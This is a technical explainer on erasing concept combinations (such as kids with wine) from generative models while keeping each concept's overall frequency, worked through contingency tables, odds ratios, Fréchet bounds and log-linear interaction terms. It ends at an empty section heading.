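# Can a model's joint associations be edited without disturbing its marginal distributions?

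## What it means to delete a combination and keep its parts

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses some chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. The target can be one person's records, a copyrighted character, a dangerous skill, or a combination of concepts that are harmless separately. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "kids" and "wine". A model that makes images from written requests should be able to draw children, and it should be able to draw a glass of wine, but a request that joins the two with the word "drink" produces a picture of underage drinking.

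Nie and colleagues, who built and tested a method for this task, call it concept combination erasing. They write a combination as a conjunction of concepts, c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ. The goal is to find new parameters that make the model much less likely to produce images on the unwanted theme but leave it with "nearly equal capability" on every other theme. A theme covers more than one phrase; for example, "kids drink wine" and "boys drink beer" belong to the same theme.

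Keeping a concept can mean at least two things. One is quality, meaning the model still draws a convincing wine glass when someone asks for one. Another is frequency, meaning wine still appears in the model's output as often as it did before. An edit can preserve quality without preserving frequency. Statisticians have long studied the frequency version on tables of counts, and their results apply to a model once its output is counted in such a table.

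### From a model to a table of counts

A generative model is, for this purpose, a probability distribution that one can sample from. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the general recipe: collect examples from an unknown data distribution, fit a neural network whose own distribution comes as close to it as possible, then draw new examples from the network. In a diffusion model, a common kind for images, each draw starts as random noise and the network removes the noise step by step. Language models get their distribution by another route. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, defines such a model as a probability measure on sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), built from one conditional probability after another:

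P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Training fits these probabilities to the corpus. Aboulalaâ points out that a high probability therefore means a text is typical, not that it is correct. By the same reasoning, it doesn't mean the text is acceptable. If the training data often pair kids with wine, a well-fitted model will pair them about as often.

People rarely sample from these models blindly. They write a prompt, and each prompt has its own distribution over outputs. *Do I look like a `cat.n.01` to you?* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, uses exactly this set-up for its metrics, with one probability measure over the space of images for each concept. So the question of how often a model draws wine has no answer until one says which requests the model receives, and in what proportions. That mix is the *prompt distribution*. If π(q) is the share of prompt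 q, then

P(kids and wine) = Σ_q π(q) × P(kids and wine | q)

and a different mix gives a different number from the same model.

The other ingredient is a pair of *detectors*, which are classifiers or rules for human raters for determining whether a concept is present in an output. They must also cover hard cases, such as a sixteen-year-old or a glass of grape juice.

The rest is counting. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible images that contain wine, so one draws a prompt, draws an image, records what the two detectors find, and repeats. After 1,000 images the tally might look like this (the numbers are invented):

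| | Wine | No wine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kids | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No kids | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Dividing the four inner counts by 1,000 gives the *joint distribution* of the two concepts: 0.04 for both, 0.16 for kids only, 0.06 for wine only and 0.74 for neither. Dividing the totals at the edges by 1,000 gives the *marginal distributions*, or *margins*. Kids appear with probability 0.20 and wine with probability 0.10, whether or not the other does. The *conjunction* is the event that both appear, which has probability 0.04.

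*Association* compares how often two things occur together (the conjunction) with how often each occurs overall (the margins). If kids and wine were independent, they would appear together in 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 of the images, or 20 in 1,000. They appear together in 40, twice as many. The logarithm of that ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), here log₂ 2 = 1. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) applies PMI to the captions of LAION-400M, a large image-text dataset, to separate how often two words occur together from how often each occurs at all, since two common words will share many captions by chance. The odds ratio is a similar measure computed from the same four cells, and it is more convenient for describing edits.

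The conjunction of two concepts is distinct from their association, because the concepts can appear together in some images even when they do so less often than chance implies. Suppose the totals stay at 200 and 100, but only 5 images contain both kids and wine. That overlap is below the chance level of 20, which is plausibly closer to how real photographs look, but the conjunction still occurs. An edit with an *independence target* brings the overlap to 20 images, which halves it in the original table but quadruples it in the altered one. A provider worried about underage drinking presumably wants a *zero target*, under which the conjunction never occurs.

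The 40 in the corner of this table depends jointly on the model's parameters, the prompts and the detectors. The table isn't stored anywhere in the network, so an engineer cannot set that cell to zero directly. An engineer can change the parameters, or change the data and retrain, and then measure the table again.

### Forget sets, retain sets and two senses of unlearning

Classical unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on how researchers use the term, defines it for a model trained on a dataset D. The *forget set* F is the part of D whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set*, D \ F, is the rest. The reference for success is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training involves randomness, the comparison is between distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the edited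 and retrained models have the same distribution, and approximate if the distance between their distributions stays below a chosen tolerance.

One can measure that distance on the parameters or on behaviour. Measuring it on behaviour requires a prompt distribution and a sampling rule. The behavioural distance bears directly on the table above, because two models that behave identically on the same prompts must have identical tables. Models with identical tables can still differ in many other ways.

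Much of the work that goes by the same name has a different aim, such as getting a model to stop helping with weapons or to lose an artistic style. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, want separate words for the two. *Untraining* removes the influence of the particular examples in a forget set S. *Unlearning*, in their sense, treats S as a sample of some concept or behaviour and removes the whole of it. Write A for the training algorithm and S_full for all the examples of that behaviour in D. Then:

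- untraining aims to match A(D \ S), a model that never saw the examples in S;
- unlearning aims to match A(D \ S_full), a model that never saw any example of the behaviour.

They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with shapes. A dataset has many circles and few stars, and the forget set consists of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the forgotten circles right because it can generalise from the other circles, but it gets the forgotten star wrong. After unlearning, it gets all the circles and all the stars wrong. The two can differ even more. If the forget set holds only examples that the model never memorised, perfect untraining leaves the model unchanged, while unlearning must change it a lot.

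Researchers currently use inconsistent terminology. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for retraining without a specified set of data, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". Yoon and colleagues would classify most other uses as suppression, editing or alignment. The two groups disagree about words, but both want researchers to name the reference model against which they judge success, and naming one is the hard part when the target is a combination.

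### Why a combination fits neither description

Suppose the training images have the same proportions as the table, and let the forget set be every image with both kids and wine. This is a good forget set, as precise as the detectors. But removing it also removes two of every five wine images, so the retrained model learns about wine from a smaller and different sample. The retrained model may also still draw kids with wine, because image models are good at combining things they have only seen apart. Nie and colleagues illustrate this with Superman: a model that has unlearned him may still produce a lookalike from "male", "blue tights" and "red cape". Untraining could therefore succeed completely by its own definition and still leave the model able to produce pictures of underage drinking when prompted.

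Unlearning in the wider sense does no better here, even though Triantafillou and colleagues designed it for concepts. The forget set already contains every example of the combination, so S and S_full are the same set, and as they note, the two goals then coincide. To get a reference model that cannot draw kids with wine, one would probably have to enlarge the forget set to include every example of kids or every example of wine, and the model would then lose one of the parts as well.

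Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours for which removing a well-defined subset of the data gives a meaningful reference. They leave out general abilities such as edge detection, which a model may learn from many different examples. The examples of a combination form a clear subset, but the model's ability to produce that combination need not come from them.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) had already made the general argument. It distinguishes *observed information*, the data presented to the model during training, from *latent information*, which can be elicited from the model because it has learned patterns across that data. It uses the term "higher-order concepts" for complex mixtures of the two, such as "basketball" and "artistic style". Retraining can remove observed information because engineers can delete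 particular items from the dataset, but a latent pattern has no definite list of items to delete. Deleting too few leaves the pattern in the remaining data, while deleting enough to be sure of removing it also removes useful material. To remove Spiderman, for example, one might delete comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form.

Their safety example involves a combination, though they don't call it one. The individual lessons in a high-school chemistry curriculum are innocuous, but together they contain enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Deleting all of high-school chemistry to prevent this would remove far too much.

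Bogen and colleagues also give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it can produce a recognisable Mickey, because people's personal photographs, from Disney World for example, include him. This is good evidence that content can get into a model despite restrictions on its training data. It is weaker evidence that a model can use latent patterns to produce something it never saw, since the photographs did show Mickey and the model did not have to assemble him from parts. Bogen and colleagues accept that removing data could make similar outputs less likely, and deny only that it guarantees anything. Experiments are needed to find out how often a model with no joint examples still draws kids with wine.

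The alternative to removal is what they call *suppression*: further training, direct edits to the model, or filters around it, all of which act on the model's outputs. Suppression can reach latent information, again without guarantees. An edit that deletes a combination and keeps its parts fits better under suppression than under data deletion. Yoon and colleagues would agree, because they treat this kind of request as *policy-defined*, meaning that somebody has to choose what counts. For example, a picture of a toddler at a table where the parents are drinking wine sets off both detectors but shows no underage drinking, and inspecting the training data won't settle whether the picture should be removed.

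There is also a way of stating the goal on distributions directly, which gets closer to the table. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, take a distribution p₁ to forget and a distribution p₂ to preserve, and look for an edited distribution p that satisfies

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second distribution stands in for the first (zero if they are equal). A large α means thorough removal and a small ε means good preservation. For bell curves with a shared covariance they derive the best available trade. With K = KL(p₁ ‖ p₂), the smallest possible ε is (√α − √K)² for any α of at least K. If K is 1, removal up to α = 1 costs nothing, and α = 4 costs ε = 1. The more alike the two distributions are, the smaller K is and the less forgetting comes free. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical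 Unlearning of Distributions*, recast the problem as a hypothesis test and work out the same kind of frontier for a broad class of distributions.

For kids and wine, this framework has a solution that is too easy. Let p₁ be the images with both concepts and p₂ all the other images. The two have no images in common, so choosing p = p₂ removes p₁ completely and preserves p₂ perfectly. But in p₂, kids appear in 160 of 960 images, about 17%, down from 20%, and wine appears in 60 of 960, about 6%, down from 10%. Both marginals have fallen, even though everything outside the overlap has kept its relative proportions.

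That fall comes from arithmetic on four numbers, so even a perfect editing tool that made the same choice would produce it. Editing a real network has further effects because the same parameters produce the kids, the wine and the two together. Nie and colleagues describe a combination and its parts as "semantically entangled". When wine becomes rarer or worse after an edit, the change may be a mathematical consequence of removing the overlap, or it may come from the way networks are built, in which case a better method might avoid it.

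## Two concepts: what must move when the overlap is removed

The side effects that come from arithmetic are the same for every model, so an invented table is enough to work them out. Let A be "the image contains a cat" and B be "the image is a sketch". Suppose that a model, under some prompt distribution, produces them with these probabilities:

| | Sketch | Not a sketch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
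| Cat | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| No cat | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

If style had nothing to do with subject, cat sketches would make up 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the output. They make up four times that. The *odds ratio* expresses this association using all four cells. Among cat images, the odds of a sketch are 0.02 to 0.08, or 1 to 4. Among images without a cat, they are 0.03 to 0.87, or 1 to 29. Dividing 1/4 by 1/29 gives 7.25, which is the same as

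P(both) × P(neither) / [P(cat only) × P(sketch only)] = (0.02 × 0.87) / (0.08 × 0.03) = 7.25

Two independent concepts have an odds ratio of 1.

### One free number

Four probabilities that add up to 1 can be specified with three numbers. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (2022) explains that the two margins and the odds ratio can serve as these three. If an engineer holds P(cat) and P(sketch) fixed, choosing one more number, such as the size of the overlap, therefore determines the rest of the table.

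Suppose the overlap falls by d. The cat row must still add up to 0.10, so "cat only" rises by d. The sketch column must still add up to 0.05, so "sketch only" rises by d as well. The bottom row must still add up to 0.90, and since "sketch only" has gone up, "neither" has to come down by d:

| | Sketch | Not a sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | −d | +d |
| No cat | +d | −d |

Yule (1912) described this *compensation pattern* in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*: the gap between a cell's actual frequency and its frequency under independence has the same size in all four cells, and is positive on one diagonal and negative on the other. In the cat table the gap is 0.015.

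The fall in "neither" is easy to overlook. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images are cat sketches, and the edit turns them all into cat photographs. The number of cats stays the same, but the number of sketches falls by 200. The only way to replace those sketches without altering the cat images is to turn 200 of the 8,700 "neither" images, such as photographs of houses, into sketches of houses. Removing 200 cat sketches therefore requires changing 400 images. No method can do it with fewer, because each of the four counts must change by 200, and changing one image changes only two counts, by one each.

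So an edit that keeps both margins must alter some outputs that involved neither concept. This change is small for the model as a whole, since the group of images with neither concept shrinks by about 2%. It is large for sketches of other things, which increase from 300 to 500.

### The independence target and the zero target

The independence target is an overlap of 0.005, so d is 0.015. The cells become 0.005 for both, 0.095 for cat only, 0.045 for sketch only and 0.855 for neither. Before the edit, 20% of cat images were sketches, compared with 3.3% of other images. Afterwards, both figures are 5%, the overall rate of sketches.

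Removing the association still leaves 50 cat sketches in every 10,000 images, or about 5,000 in every million a provider serves.

Removing the conjunction requires d = 0.02, which makes the cells 0, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. None of the cat images are then sketches, while the share of sketches among other images rises to 5.6%, so the two concepts are associated again, this time negatively. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, classify an empty overlap as perfect negative dependence. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, likewise treats an empty cell as the dominant feature of a table's dependence, because it makes two outcomes incompatible whatever the other cells contain.

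Under the independence target, the model can therefore choose an image's style without regard to its subject, but under the zero target the style has to depend on whether there is a cat. Someone who asks to "break" the link between cats and sketches has described the independence target, but may well want the zero target.

### Deleting the overlap and rescaling

A simpler edit is to discard every cat sketch and sample again, which lowers both margins, as it did for kids and wine. Dividing the other three cells by 0.98, so they sum to 1, takes P(cat) from 0.10 to about 0.082 and P(sketch) from 0.05 to about 0.031. P(sketch) falls more because two fifths of the sketches were of cats, while only one fifth of the cats were sketches. In general, deleting an overlap of size z changes a margin u to (u − z)/(1 − z), which is smaller than u unless u is 1.

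| | Both | Cat only | Sketch only | Neither | P(cat) | P(sketch) | P(sketch given cat) | P(sketch given no cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.870 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| Independence target | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Zero target | 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.850 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Deletion and rescaling | 0 | 0.082 | 0.031 | 0.888 | 0.082 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |

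Deletion does preserve something that the zero target disturbs, which is the rate of sketches among images without a cat. No edit that empties the overlap and keeps P(cat) can preserve both this rate and the margin, because

P(sketch) = P(cat) × P(sketch given cat) + P(no cat) × P(sketch given no cat)

When the first product drops to zero, either the total falls or sketches become more common where there is no cat, so the instruction "leave sketches as they were" is ambiguous. A provider who mainly wants unrelated requests to be unaffected has a good reason to prefer deletion and accept lower marginal probabilities, but one who wants the overall mix of styles to stay the same has to accept more sketches of other things.

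Deletion can also stop at independence, where the odds ratio is 1. About 28 cat sketches remain at that point if the other three counts stay at 800, 300 and 8,700 (800 × 300 / 8,700), compared with 50 if the margins are fixed.

### How far the overlap can move

Whether the zero target is possible at all depends on the margins. Write u for P(cat), v for P(sketch) and z for the overlap. The four cells are then

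| | Sketch | Not a sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | z | u − z |
| No cat | v − z | 1 − u − v + z |

None of them can be negative. The top left cell requires z ≥ 0, and the bottom right requires z ≥ u + v − 1. The other two require z ≤ u and z ≤ v. Together these conditions give

max(0, u + v − 1) ≤ z ≤ min(u, v)

These are the *Fréchet bounds*, which *Generalized Fréchet Bounds for Cell Entries in Multidimensional Contingency Tables* (Uhler and Richards, 2017) extends to tables with more dimensions. In the cat table, the overlap can be anything from 0 to 0.05, so it can be removed without changing the margins. If cats appeared in 70% of images and sketches made up 60%, at least 30% of the images would have to be cat sketches, and removing the overlap would require lowering the two margins by a combined 0.30. Margins that high come from narrow requests, and for a single prompt that asks for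 a cat sketch, the lower bound can be close to 1.

The independence target, uv, never has this problem. It is at least u + v − 1, because the difference is (1 − u)(1 − v), which cannot be negative, and it is never larger than u or v.

When both concepts are rare, their overlap can rise further above its value under independence than it can fall below it. The overlap of cats and sketches, for example, can rise from 0.005 by 0.045 but fall by only 0.005. Yule noticed that the largest possible departures in the two directions generally differ, which causes problems for some popular measures of association.

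### The odds ratio from Yule to Mosteller

The odds ratio has simpler rivals, and Yule's paper explains what is wrong with them. He wanted to compare how closely vaccination went with recovery in three sets of smallpox records: 4,703 patients in Sheffield, 357 in Leicester, and 11,426 at the Homerton and Fulham hospitals in London. He tried three obvious indices:

- the recovery rate of the vaccinated minus that of the unvaccinated;
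- the share of vaccinated people among those who recovered minus their share among those who died;
- the excess of vaccinated recoveries over the number expected under independence, divided by the number of patients.

| | Difference in recovery rates | Difference in vaccinated shares | Excess over independence | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 0.448 | 0.512 | 0.046 | 19.5 |
| Leicester | 0.110 | 0.491 | 0.027 | 13.5 |
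| Homerton and Fulham | 0.358 | 0.466 | 0.062 | 9.2 |

Each of the three indices ranks the places in a different order. Leicester scores low on the difference in recovery rates because its epidemic was mild. Unvaccinated patients there recovered 88% of the time, so the difference could not have exceeded 0.12 even if every vaccinated patient had lived.

Yule preferred a coefficient he had introduced in 1900, called Q, which equals (ω − 1)/(ω + 1), where ω is the odds ratio, and runs from −1 to 1. He thought its great merit was that it stays the same when a whole row or column of the table is multiplied by any positive number. The number of people vaccinated in a town depended on how keenly the authorities enforced the law, and he thought a measure of association should not depend on that. To make the three places comparable by eye, he rescaled each table until all its totals were equal. He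 described the result as the work of an "omnipotent demon" who raised the fatality rate and the unvaccinated share to 50% "without otherwise altering the facts".

The same rescaling works on the cat table. If half of all images showed cats and half of all images were sketches, keeping the odds ratio at 7.25 would put about 0.365 in "both", 0.365 in "neither" and 0.135 in each of the other cells. The overlap would be 18 times as large as in the original table.

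In 1968, the American statistician Frederick Mosteller used the procedure to define association. As Geenens recounts, he proposed thinking of a table as having a "basic nucleus which describes its association", shared by every table that can be made from it by rescaling rows and columns. His example, reproduced in lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2010), is a table of grades by gender. Two men and three women have high grades, and one man and four women have low ones. Doubling the men and multiplying the women by ten gives 4 men and 30 women with high grades, and 2 men and 40 women with low ones. The odds ratio is 8/3 in both tables, as it should be if the association does not depend on how many men and women are in the sample.

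*A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof of the converse, that two tables with no empty cells and the same odds ratio differ only by such a rescaling. The odds ratio therefore contains all the information in a two-by-two table that rescaling does not change. Detectors that distinguish more than presence and absence need more than one odds ratio. *Identifying treatment effects on categorical outcomes in IV models* (2025) uses (R − 1) × (S − 1) of them for a table with R rows and S columns, so four animals and three styles would need six.

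The invariance also helps with measurement. An evaluator may find it convenient to inspect 1,000 cat images and 1,000 others, although cats make up only a tenth of the output. Stern, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Invariance of Multiplicative Contrasts under Margin Constraints in Contingency Tables*, show when fixing a margin in advance changes what a Bayesian statistician should conclude. They assume that prior beliefs about the margin are independent of prior beliefs about the proportions within each row. For a quantity that is a product of powers of the cell probabilities, fixing the row totals makes no difference if the exponents in each row add up to zero. The odds ratio meets this condition because each row has one exponent of +1 and one of −1, but the probability of a cat sketch does not, because its only nonzero exponent is a 1 in the cat row. An evaluator who samples this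 way can therefore estimate the odds ratio directly, but needs separate information on how common cats are to estimate how often the model draws cat sketches.

### Setting the margins and the association separately

An edit that changes an association and leaves the margins alone makes sense only if the two can vary separately. Rudas and Bergsma (2023), in *Marginal Models*, call this *variation independence*: any possible value of one quantity can occur together with any possible value of the other. The odds ratio and the margins have this property when all four cells are positive. The proof, which follows Lin's, uses the table of u, v and z above. Its odds ratio is

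ω(z) = z(1 − u − v + z) / [(u − z)(v − z)]

As z grows with u and v fixed, both factors in the numerator of ω increase and both factors in the denominator decrease, so ω increases throughout. It approaches zero near the lower Fréchet bound, where a factor in the numerator approaches zero, and grows without limit near the upper bound, where a factor in the denominator does. Since ω changes smoothly in between, it takes every positive value exactly once. Any pair of margins strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be combined with any positive odds ratio, and each choice determines a single table. With two concepts there is nothing left to optimise, although one can still measure how far the new table is from the old in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

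Finding the table means solving a quadratic equation for z:

(ω − 1)z² − [1 + (ω − 1)(u + v)]z + ωuv = 0

For the cat margins, cutting the odds ratio from 7.25 to 0.1 gives z ≈ 0.00058. About six images in 10,000 are therefore still cat sketches, and some would remain at any positive odds ratio.

The proof covers only positive cells, so it doesn't extend to a zero target. Multiplying the rows and columns of a positive table by positive numbers can't empty a cell. An odds ratio of zero also doesn't show which cell is empty, since, as Geenens notes, it could be either "both" or "neither". If cats and sketches had margins of 0.70 and 0.60, driving the odds ratio to zero would empty "neither" and leave 30% of the images as cat sketches. Someone checking a zero target should therefore measure the overlap itself.

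### Measures that depend on the margins

Rudas and Bergsma use an invented trial to show what goes wrong without variation independence. In it, 20 of 100 treated men do well, against 10 of 100 untreated men, while for women the numbers are 60 and 40. The difference of proportions is 0.1 for men and 0.2 for women, so the treatment looks twice as effective for women, although the odds ratio is 2.25 for both. But only 30 men did well in total, so the difference for men could not have been above 0.3, while the difference for women could have reached 1. The observed difference is therefore a third of its maximum for men and a fifth for women.

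For the cat table, P(sketch given cat) minus P(sketch given no cat) is 0.17. With the margins fixed, this difference can only range from −0.056 to 0.5, so an engineer could not reach a target of −0.2 without changing the margins.

The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, has the same weakness. Machine-learning researchers know it as the Matthews correlation coefficient, and by Pohle and colleagues' count of search results it is far more popular than Q. They argue that it really measures how close two events are to being the same event, which is useful for judging a classifier but misleading as a measure of dependence. They recommend Q or Cole's coefficient, which divides the gap from independence by the largest gap the margins allow in that direction. The measures give these values for the cat table and its two edited versions:

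| | Original | Independence target | Zero target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 7.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Yule's Q | 0.76 | 0 | −1 |
| Cole's coefficient | 0.33 | 0 | −1 |
| Difference of proportions | 0.17 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.23 | 0 | −0.08 |

After the zero target, the model never draws a cat sketch, yet phi is only −0.08, a value usually read as almost no relationship. Phi is this small because the concepts are so rare that their overlap would be close to zero even if they were independent.

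Significance tests can't replace the odds ratio as a measure of association. *A geometric power analysis for general log-linear models* (2023) points out that tables with the same odds ratio but different margins can have very different values of chi-square, the usual statistic for testing independence. In a sample of 1,000 images with exactly the proportions of the cat table, chi-square is about 53. Rescaling the table to equal margins raises chi-square to about 210, while the odds ratio stays at 7.25.

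These disagreements matter only when the margins change. Under the definition in *Comparing measures of association in 2x2 probability tables* (2013), an association measure must increase with the odds ratio when the margins are fixed. So if an edit preserves both margins, all such measures agree on whether the association went up or down. Real edits will usually change the margins somewhat, and then the choice of measure can determine whether the edit appears to have worked.

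### No measure has every desirable property

Variation independence alone doesn't justify choosing the odds ratio, because Cole's coefficient can also take any value from −1 to 1 whatever the margins are. Cole's coefficient does fail Yule's rescaling test, rising from 0.33 to 0.46 when one gives the cat table equal margins, but this counts as a fault only if one accepts that rescaling leaves association unchanged. Lin adds that the nucleus captures one well-defined notion of a relation and that there may be others. Rudas and Bergsma warn that the odds ratio has problems as a measure of how well a treatment works.

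The odds ratio changes when one adds cases in which neither thing appears, because "neither" is one of its four cells. This problem is particularly relevant to generative models. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (2013), from research on finding patterns in transaction records, lists *null invariance*, which means staying the same when such cases are added, among the properties people have wanted in a measure. Suppose the model also receives 10,000 requests for photographs of buildings, and none of the results contains a cat or is a sketch. The "neither" count goes from 8,700 to 18,700 and the odds ratio rises from 7.25 to about 15.6, even though the model is unchanged and draws exactly as many cats, sketches and cat sketches as before.

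A measure that excludes images with neither concept avoids this. One such measure is the share of images with both concepts among those with at least one. It is 200 out of 1,300, or 15%, with or without the buildings. But its range depends on the margins. With cats at 0.10 and sketches at 0.05, it cannot exceed 50%.

The only measures that combine null invariance with Yule's rescaling property are useless ones that give every table the same value. By Lin's result, a measure unchanged by rescaling can depend only on the odds ratio. Changing the "neither" count alone can give the odds ratio any positive value, so a measure that also ignores this count must be the same for all odds ratios. *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis* concludes that analysts should examine a measure's properties before choosing it for a given application, since different measures can give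 conflicting results for the same pattern.

The odds ratio is a natural choice for an edit with an independence target, as long as the prompt distribution is the same before and after the edit. For a zero target, the probability of the conjunction is a more direct measure. If an evaluator publishes all four cells, readers can calculate either measure and check whether other sketches replaced the missing cat sketches or sketches became rarer overall.

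## Three or more concepts: removing one interaction among many

Once the margins of a two-concept table are fixed, one number is left to choose. A three-concept table has eight cells, which take seven numbers to specify, and the margins fix only three of these. The other four describe associations among the concepts, so anyone editing the table has to choose which of them to change.

Suppose we add a third detector, for balls of yarn, and another invented model produces cats, sketches and yarn with these probabilities. The subscripts show whether a cat, a sketch and yarn, in that order, are present (1) or absent (0).

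| Image contains | Cell | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, sketch and yarn | p₁₁₁ | 0.010 |
| Cat and sketch only | p₁₁₀ | 0.030 |
| Cat and yarn only | p₁₀₁ | 0.030 |
| Sketch and yarn only | p₀₁₁ | 0.020 |
| Cat only | p₁₀₀ | 0.050 |
| Sketch only | p₀₁₀ | 0.040 |
| Yarn only | p₀₀₁ | 0.005 |
| None of them | p₀₀₀ | 0.815 |

The single-concept margins are 0.12 for cats, 0.10 for sketches and 0.065 for yarn. The pairwise margins, which count a pair whether or not the third concept is present, are 0.04 for cat and sketch, 0.04 for cat and yarn, and 0.03 for sketch and yarn. Suppose the provider wants to remove sketches of cats with yarn and keep everything else.

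### The log-linear expansion

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 or 0 according to whether the image has a cat, is a sketch and has yarn. The logarithm of each cell is then a sum of terms for single concepts, pairs and the triple:

log p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + θ₁₂x₁x₂ + θ₁₃x₁x₃ + θ₂₃x₂x₃ + θ₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃

This assumes nothing about the model, since eight coefficients can reproduce any eight positive numbers. Albers, Marriott and Tatsuno (2025), in *Using Information Geometry to Characterize Higher-Order Interactions in EEG*, use the same expansion to look for three-way interactions in electrical recordings from the scalp. One finds the coefficients by switching concepts on one at a time. With everything absent, θ₀ = log p₀₀₀. Adding a cat gives θ₁ = log(p₁₀₀ / p₀₀₀). Adding a sketch as well gives

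θ₁₂ = log [p₁₁₀ p₀₀₀ / (p₁₀₀ p₀₁₀)]

and adding yarn gives

θ₁₂₃ = log [p₁₁₁ p₁₀₀ p₀₁₀ p₀₀₁ / (p₁₁₀ p₁₀₁ p₀₁₁ p₀₀₀)]

The same pattern works for any number of concepts. The coefficient for a set S is a sum over every subset of S, where each term is the log-probability of an image with exactly the concepts in that subset. The term is added if the subset leaves out an even number of members of S and subtracted if it leaves out an odd number.

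θ₁₂ is the log odds ratio between cats and sketches among images without yarn, where the odds ratio is about 12.2. Among images with yarn, it is p₁₁₁p₀₀₁ / (p₁₀₁p₀₁₁) = 1/12. The three-way coefficient is the logarithm of the second odds ratio divided by the first, which comes to −4.99. In words, a three-way interaction is the amount by which the presence of one concept changes the association between the other two. It comes out the same whichever concept one treats as the third. In this model cats and sketches go together when there is no yarn and avoid each other when there is.

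Three concepts can have a negative interaction and still appear together more often than they would if they were independent. Under independence, 0.12 × 0.10 × 0.065 = 0.00078 of the images would contain all three, and the model produces almost 13 times as many. The interaction is negative because the pairs are so strongly associated that one would expect even more triples.

### One table for each choice of margins and interactions

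Lin also extends the two-concept proof above to N concepts. For any margins strictly between 0 and 1, and any real values for all the coefficients that involve two or more concepts, exactly one positive joint distribution has those margins and coefficients.

The proof codes presence as +1 and absence as −1. Let R(x) collect the chosen terms for two or more concepts. Every positive table with those terms has the form

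p(x) = exp[R(x) + h₁x₁ + … + h_N x_N] / Z(h)

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the numbers h₁, …, h_N are free, so the task is to show that each set of margins comes from exactly one h.

Let A(h) = log Z(h). Its derivative with respect to hᵢ is the average of xᵢ, which equals 2P(i) − 1 and so determines the margin of concept i. Its second derivatives are the covariances of the x's. No weighted sum of the concepts is constant in a positive table, so every such sum has positive variance and A is strictly convex. A strictly convex function never has the same gradient at two points, so no two choices of h give the same margins.

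It remains to show that some h gives the desired margins. Let mᵢ be the target average of xᵢ, and consider A(h) − (m₁h₁ + … + m_N h_N). A(h) grows at least as fast as |h₁| + … + |h_N|, and each mᵢ is strictly between −1 and 1, so the difference grows without limit in every direction. It therefore has a minimum, where the slopes of A equal the target averages.

Lin presents this as an explicit version of older results. Bergsma and Rudas showed in 2002 that one can choose single-concept margins and suitable conditional odds ratios independently, and that the two together determine a positive joint distribution. *The empirical discrete copula process* (Geenens, Kojadinovic and Martini, 2025) treats variables with any finite number of categories and allows some empty cells.

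Lin calls the family of tables that share all their coefficients for two or more concepts a *dependence nucleus*, after Mosteller's "basic nucleus". As with two concepts, rescaling turns any member into any other. *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* (Geenens, 2023) proposes defining dependence as the information that is necessary and sufficient to identify a joint distribution once its margins are known, and the nucleus matches this definition.

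The member of the nucleus with uniform margins, in which each concept appears in half of the images, is a convenient representative and defines the *discrete copula*. Geenens and colleagues obtain it as the I-projection of the original table, meaning the table with uniform margins that is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. They show that projecting it back onto the original margins recovers the original table. They also prove that the copula computed from a random sample converges to the true one with approximately normal errors, so an evaluator with only a sample of images could put error bars on it.

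For ten concepts there are 10 margins and 1,013 interactions, and the theorem allows a separate target for each. It doesn't guarantee that other quantities are preserved. The single-concept coefficients θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are not margins, though statisticians often call them "main effects" or "marginal effects". Geenens and colleagues point out that they are contrasts between cells of the full table. Lin notes that keeping the interactions doesn't keep ordinary correlations, which generally change when the margins do.

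### Holding the pairwise margins as well

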